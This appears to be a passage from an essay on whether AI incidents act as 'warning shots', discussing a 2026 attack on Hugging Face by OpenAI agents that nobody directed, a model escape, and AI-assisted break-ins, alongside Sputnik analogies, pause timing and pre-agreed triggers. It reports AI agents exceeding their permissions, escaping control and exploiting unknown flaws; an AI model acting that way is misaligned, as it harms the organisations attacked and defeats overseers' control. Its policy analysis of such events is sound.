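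Sceptics may also change their minds less than campaigners hope. In a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues, people who disagreed about AI risk estimated how various events would change their views. Sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1% and expected to raise it only to about 0.25% after a series of escalating incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. People often predict their own reactions badly, though, and some sceptics may have assumed that such incidents would lead governments to deal with the danger.

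One reply is that people can learn how to interpret incidents before they happen, or from a good explanation soon afterwards. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* compares the Hugging Face attack with earlier events that got much less attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. Anthropic never published a dedicated report on that case. It disclosed an escape by Mythos in April, but in the middle of a 244-page technical document. The newsletter suggests that the summer's incidents drew attention partly because the companies themselves stressed their importance.

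This explanation is plausible, but the attacks differed in more than presentation. A person directed the Mexican attacks, whereas nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents also used a previously unknown software flaw. A company's emphasis can also mislead. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the attack was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

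### When the first incident does little harm

Experiments on near misses found that people who escape harm often become less cautious. After the Hugging Face attack, some commentators reasoned similarly. Alexander replied to the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he took to be arguing that the limited damage should make people less worried. Alexander compared this to a patient who is diagnosed with early cancer and decides it can't be serious because the first symptom is a mild cough.

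In the comparison, people learn from a first incident both that the danger is real and how much harm it did that time. Limited harm is reassuring only if later incidents are likely to resemble the first. AI models have been improving quickly, so the limited damage from one incident is weak evidence of how harmful the next will be. Alexander is right about what people ought to conclude, but many will probably conclude the opposite, and repeated harmless incidents would reinforce that conclusion.

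### Convincing but late

A frightening incident could also come too late to act on. The incidents most likely to convince sceptics will probably involve very capable systems, which companies and governments will rely on most. If an agent runs payrolls and power stations, switching it off after a terrible incident might cause a second disaster. A mild incident with a weak agent is easy to act on but also easy to ignore.

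Alexander describes a similar problem with timing a pause. In 2023 some people wanted to delay any pause until AI was good enough to help with safety research, so that each month of the pause would be more useful. He and an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon think that moment has arrived. Alexander admits that next year's AI would be even better, but points out that this is always true and would justify waiting forever. Countries would also need a long time to agree on a slowdown, so they would have to start negotiating before they wanted it to begin.

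People who still hope to benefit from a late incident can reply that an agent needn't be withdrawn completely. A hospital could stop its agent from changing prescriptions but let it keep scheduling appointments. This works only if, before the incident, the hospital has kept the two functions separate and made sure that some staff still know how to prescribe without the agent.

### The Sputnik problem

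So far, both sides have mostly assumed that alarm leads to caution, but alarm over Sputnik 1 led the United States to spend more on science and education. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Americans already knew the important facts from newspapers, which had reported the Soviet hydrogen bomb and a test of an intercontinental missile that August. An American admiral dismissed the satellite as a hunk of iron, but it frightened the public, who could imagine a larger one carrying nuclear weapons. Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed a law that put large sums into education. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, was triple its level before the launch.

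Sputnik was an effective warning, and it made the United States speed up because Americans thought the danger was that a rival was ahead. AI Impacts' definition of a "Sputnik moment" likewise includes a country recognising that competitors have a technology it lacks.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had a different effect. Leaders in Washington and Moscow had come close to a war that neither wanted, a danger they shared and could reduce together. The next year they set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, although the arms race continued.

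An AI incident is therefore more likely to speed up a race if a foreign rival's system causes it, if people are more impressed by the AI's abilities than by its developer's loss of control, or if the best defence seems to be more powerful AI. A successful cyberattack by a Chinese AI agent on an American bank would meet all three conditions. An incident in which American and Chinese companies both lost control of their own agents would meet fewer, and would give the two governments a common interest in limits.

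The Hugging Face attack could be read either way. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes an American model attacking an American company, which then used a Chinese open model (one that anyone can download and run) in its response. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University concluded that American policy should support open models good enough to compete with China's. Within a week Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open security tools.

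Part of that case rests on a misunderstanding. Some people praised the Chinese model for fighting off the attack, but Alexander points out that the attack had already succeeded. The model only helped Hugging Face's staff analyse the records, and it didn't identify the attacker. The staff needed it because American models had refused to help, and Newton reports that the Trump administration had required those restrictions as a condition of release. Restrictions that followed an earlier alarm became an argument for building more AI after this one.

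Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models after the attack. He added that a government that takes defensive tools away from companies has a duty to defend those companies. If he is right, the same incident could lead to both tighter limits on private AI and more government use of AI.

### What to prepare

Both sides want many of the same preparations and disagree mostly about timing. People who expect a warning shot have reason to hold some proposals back, and to avoid sounding so alarmed beforehand that officials stop listening. Those who doubt that one will come, or that it will help, want to press every proposal now. Soares advised people to practise on pandemic policy first. Yudkowsky suggested that people who plan to work on AI safety "later" should publish their best current plan every six months, to break the habit of postponing.

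Earlier accidents led to laws fastest when a draft law was ready, and the hopeful argument about AI warning shots depends on this pattern. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation.

Campaigners could also ask officials to commit in advance to a response. They would show a minister a realistic demonstration, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server, and ask what she would do if it happened. Her answer would be easy to forget, but it would make it harder for her to later dismiss such an event as a minor bug.

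Reporting and investigation deal with the problem of interpretation. OpenAI let outside researchers in voluntarily. When they published their 91-page report in August, alarmed messages spread on social media within hours, according to Platformer. This second wave of attention came five weeks after the first announcement and rested on much better evidence. A legal duty to investigate would produce such reports even when the company did not want one. It would also help catch concealed misbehaviour, but only if investigators looked at systems that seemed to be working well.

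A trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, for what people will do if a particular event occurs. OpenAI already had one in the April 2025 version of its safety framework, which promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached a "critical" level of hacking ability until the company had specified suitable safeguards. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels, in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. Newton wrote that this seemed to have happened. When he asked whether the model qualified, OpenAI didn't respond.

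OpenAI did pause some training, but its trigger shows how such rules can fail. A company could argue that a few flaws don't amount to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI itself decides whether the model has reached the threshold. A better trigger would name an event that outsiders can check. For example, a company might agree that if one of its agents uses a password nobody gave it, every agent of that type, including those doing unrelated work, goes back to asking for approval before each action. The agents would regain their autonomy only after an independent reviewer had found the cause.

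Triggers also make the prospect of a race less discouraging if companies or countries adopt them together. Alexander estimates that one company stopping on its own would slow AI development by less than 10%, because its staff and investors would move to rivals. He would prefer each company to promise publicly to slow down if the others do. In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would also need a way to check the other's compliance, and engineers have not finished developing the technology for that.

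### Views after the summer of 2026

The break-ins changed the stated position of at least one powerful person, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. He said this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Alexander was puzzled that the incident surprised someone who had read the literature on AI risk. But Altman's reaction is what one would expect if the hopeful argument is right, since he already knew the facts and the incident made them feel real.

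Most people who had already taken a side seem to have found support for it. Alexander became more optimistic, mainly because of the employees' letter, and thought it had raised humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points. Soares said the same letter was too little, too late. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and warns that it "might be the last one we get".

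Nobody appears to have surveyed these writers before and after the break-ins, and people who change their minds may be less likely to publish than people who feel vindicated. The two sides also judge success differently. Someone who wanted the risk taken seriously would count Altman's change of tone as a success, but someone who wanted governments to stop the most dangerous work would consider it almost no progress.
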